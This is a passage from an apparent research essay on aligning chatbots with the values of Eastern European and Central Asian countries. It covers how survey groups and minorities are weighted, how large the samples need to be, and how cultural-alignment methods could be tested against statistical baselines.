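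Models sometimes have to do more than describe a society's values, because people also ask them for help with tasks. A teacher who wants help with a lesson about families needs a text, and the text will either include same-sex couples or leave them out. The developer has to make a moral choice about such requests, which survey results can inform but not settle. The argument for reflecting majority views is therefore strongest on questions such as how large the welfare state should be, where a country has to adopt some policy and can choose a larger or smaller state while still respecting its citizens. The argument is much weaker where the majority's view concerns the standing of the people asking.

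People in the region may have their own opinions about how a chatbot should treat their values. Before talking to any model, PRISM's participants wrote a few sentences on how they wanted an AI system to behave. Asking a few thousand Poles, Bulgarians and Kazakhs the same question would show whether they want a chatbot to share their values, report them, or avoid the subject. Neither side of the dispute can cite such evidence now.

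#### Minorities and the weight they get

Both positions have a problem when "the country's view" means a national average. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm but miss considerable dissent, even when its overall error is small. Suppose 70, 20 and 10 per cent of a group choose three different answers, and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0. The prediction misplaces only a tenth of the answers, but it leaves out everyone who chose the third.

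Researchers can calculate results for each group and combine them, but they must choose how to weight the groups. For example, if Russian speakers were a third of Latvia's population and 30 per cent of them supported a policy, compared with 70 per cent of everyone else, weighting by population would give national support of 57 per cent. Giving the two groups equal weight, to protect the minority, would give 50 per cent. Dividing the Russian speakers into older and younger people and weighting all three groups equally would lower the figure to 43 per cent without any change in people's opinions.

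Population weights are the right choice for describing Latvia as a whole. For a minority, it matters more that the model can also describe that group separately when someone asks about it, and no choice of weights can guarantee this.

### Requirements for the region

Aligning models with the values of these countries would first require preference data from them. About 400 participants per country would reduce the margin of error to five percentage points, if the sample were random. For all 29 countries, that means 11,600 people, nearly eight times as many as took part in PRISM. Participants would need to rate responses in their own languages, including Russian in Latvia and Hungarian in Romania, and choose among responses that differ in substance. This is a large project, but national survey organisations already know how to draw such samples. A developer with less money could begin with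 four or five countries chosen for their differences, such as Czechia, Poland, Bulgaria, Georgia and Kazakhstan, which would be much better than using Russia alone.

Both the training data and the tests would need more questions about the economy. Only six of Jian and colleagues' 160 questions concern economic values, although their scoring gives that subject the same weight as the others. The 31 questions in *Aligned but Flattened* cover trust in companies and banks, but not state ownership or differences in income. A model could do well on both tests without accurately representing the attitudes for which the communist legacy is best documented. The prompts would also have to explain both ends of each scale in words.

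Training would also have to preserve the distribution of answers within each country. The proportional method of Zhang, Chen and colleagues is a sensible starting point and would work just as well with separate shares for older and younger Bulgarians, or for Polish churchgoers and non-churchgoers. However, the number of respondents limits how finely a sample can be divided. Dividing 1,200 people by two age groups, two levels of education and two kinds of settlement leaves an average of 150 per group, and further divisions soon leave too few.

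Wu and Bodhwani mention partial pooling as a way to steady such estimates. It moves a small group's result towards the results of similar or larger groups, with a larger shift when the group has fewer respondents. But pooling Hungarian speakers in Romania with other Romanians would assume some similarity between them, which is part of what a researcher wants to find out. Larger samples of minorities would be better where funding allows. Tests should also include questions that different groups answer similarly, because a model can exaggerate differences, as Llama 2 did with East and West Germans.

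Opinion changes, so developers would need to update the data regularly. This is easier if the survey results are added to the prompt than if the model is trained on them, because a developer can swap in new WVS, EVS and ESS results without retraining. Each result would need a date. Otherwise a model could combine Polish answers on abortion from 2017 and 2026 into a description that fits neither year.

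Finally, any such method should have to beat an average of the neighbouring countries' real answers, which Wang's better model could not do. For a fair comparison, the baseline should get the same information as the model. If the prompt contains three Bulgarian survey results, a statistical formula should also use those three, along with the Romanian and Serbian data, to predict the fourth. The test should withhold some Bulgarian questions entirely and, in a second round, all the Bulgarian data. A method that cannot beat the formula may still make a chatbot more pleasant for Bulgarians to use, but researchers would have no reason to prefer it as a source on what Bulgarians think.
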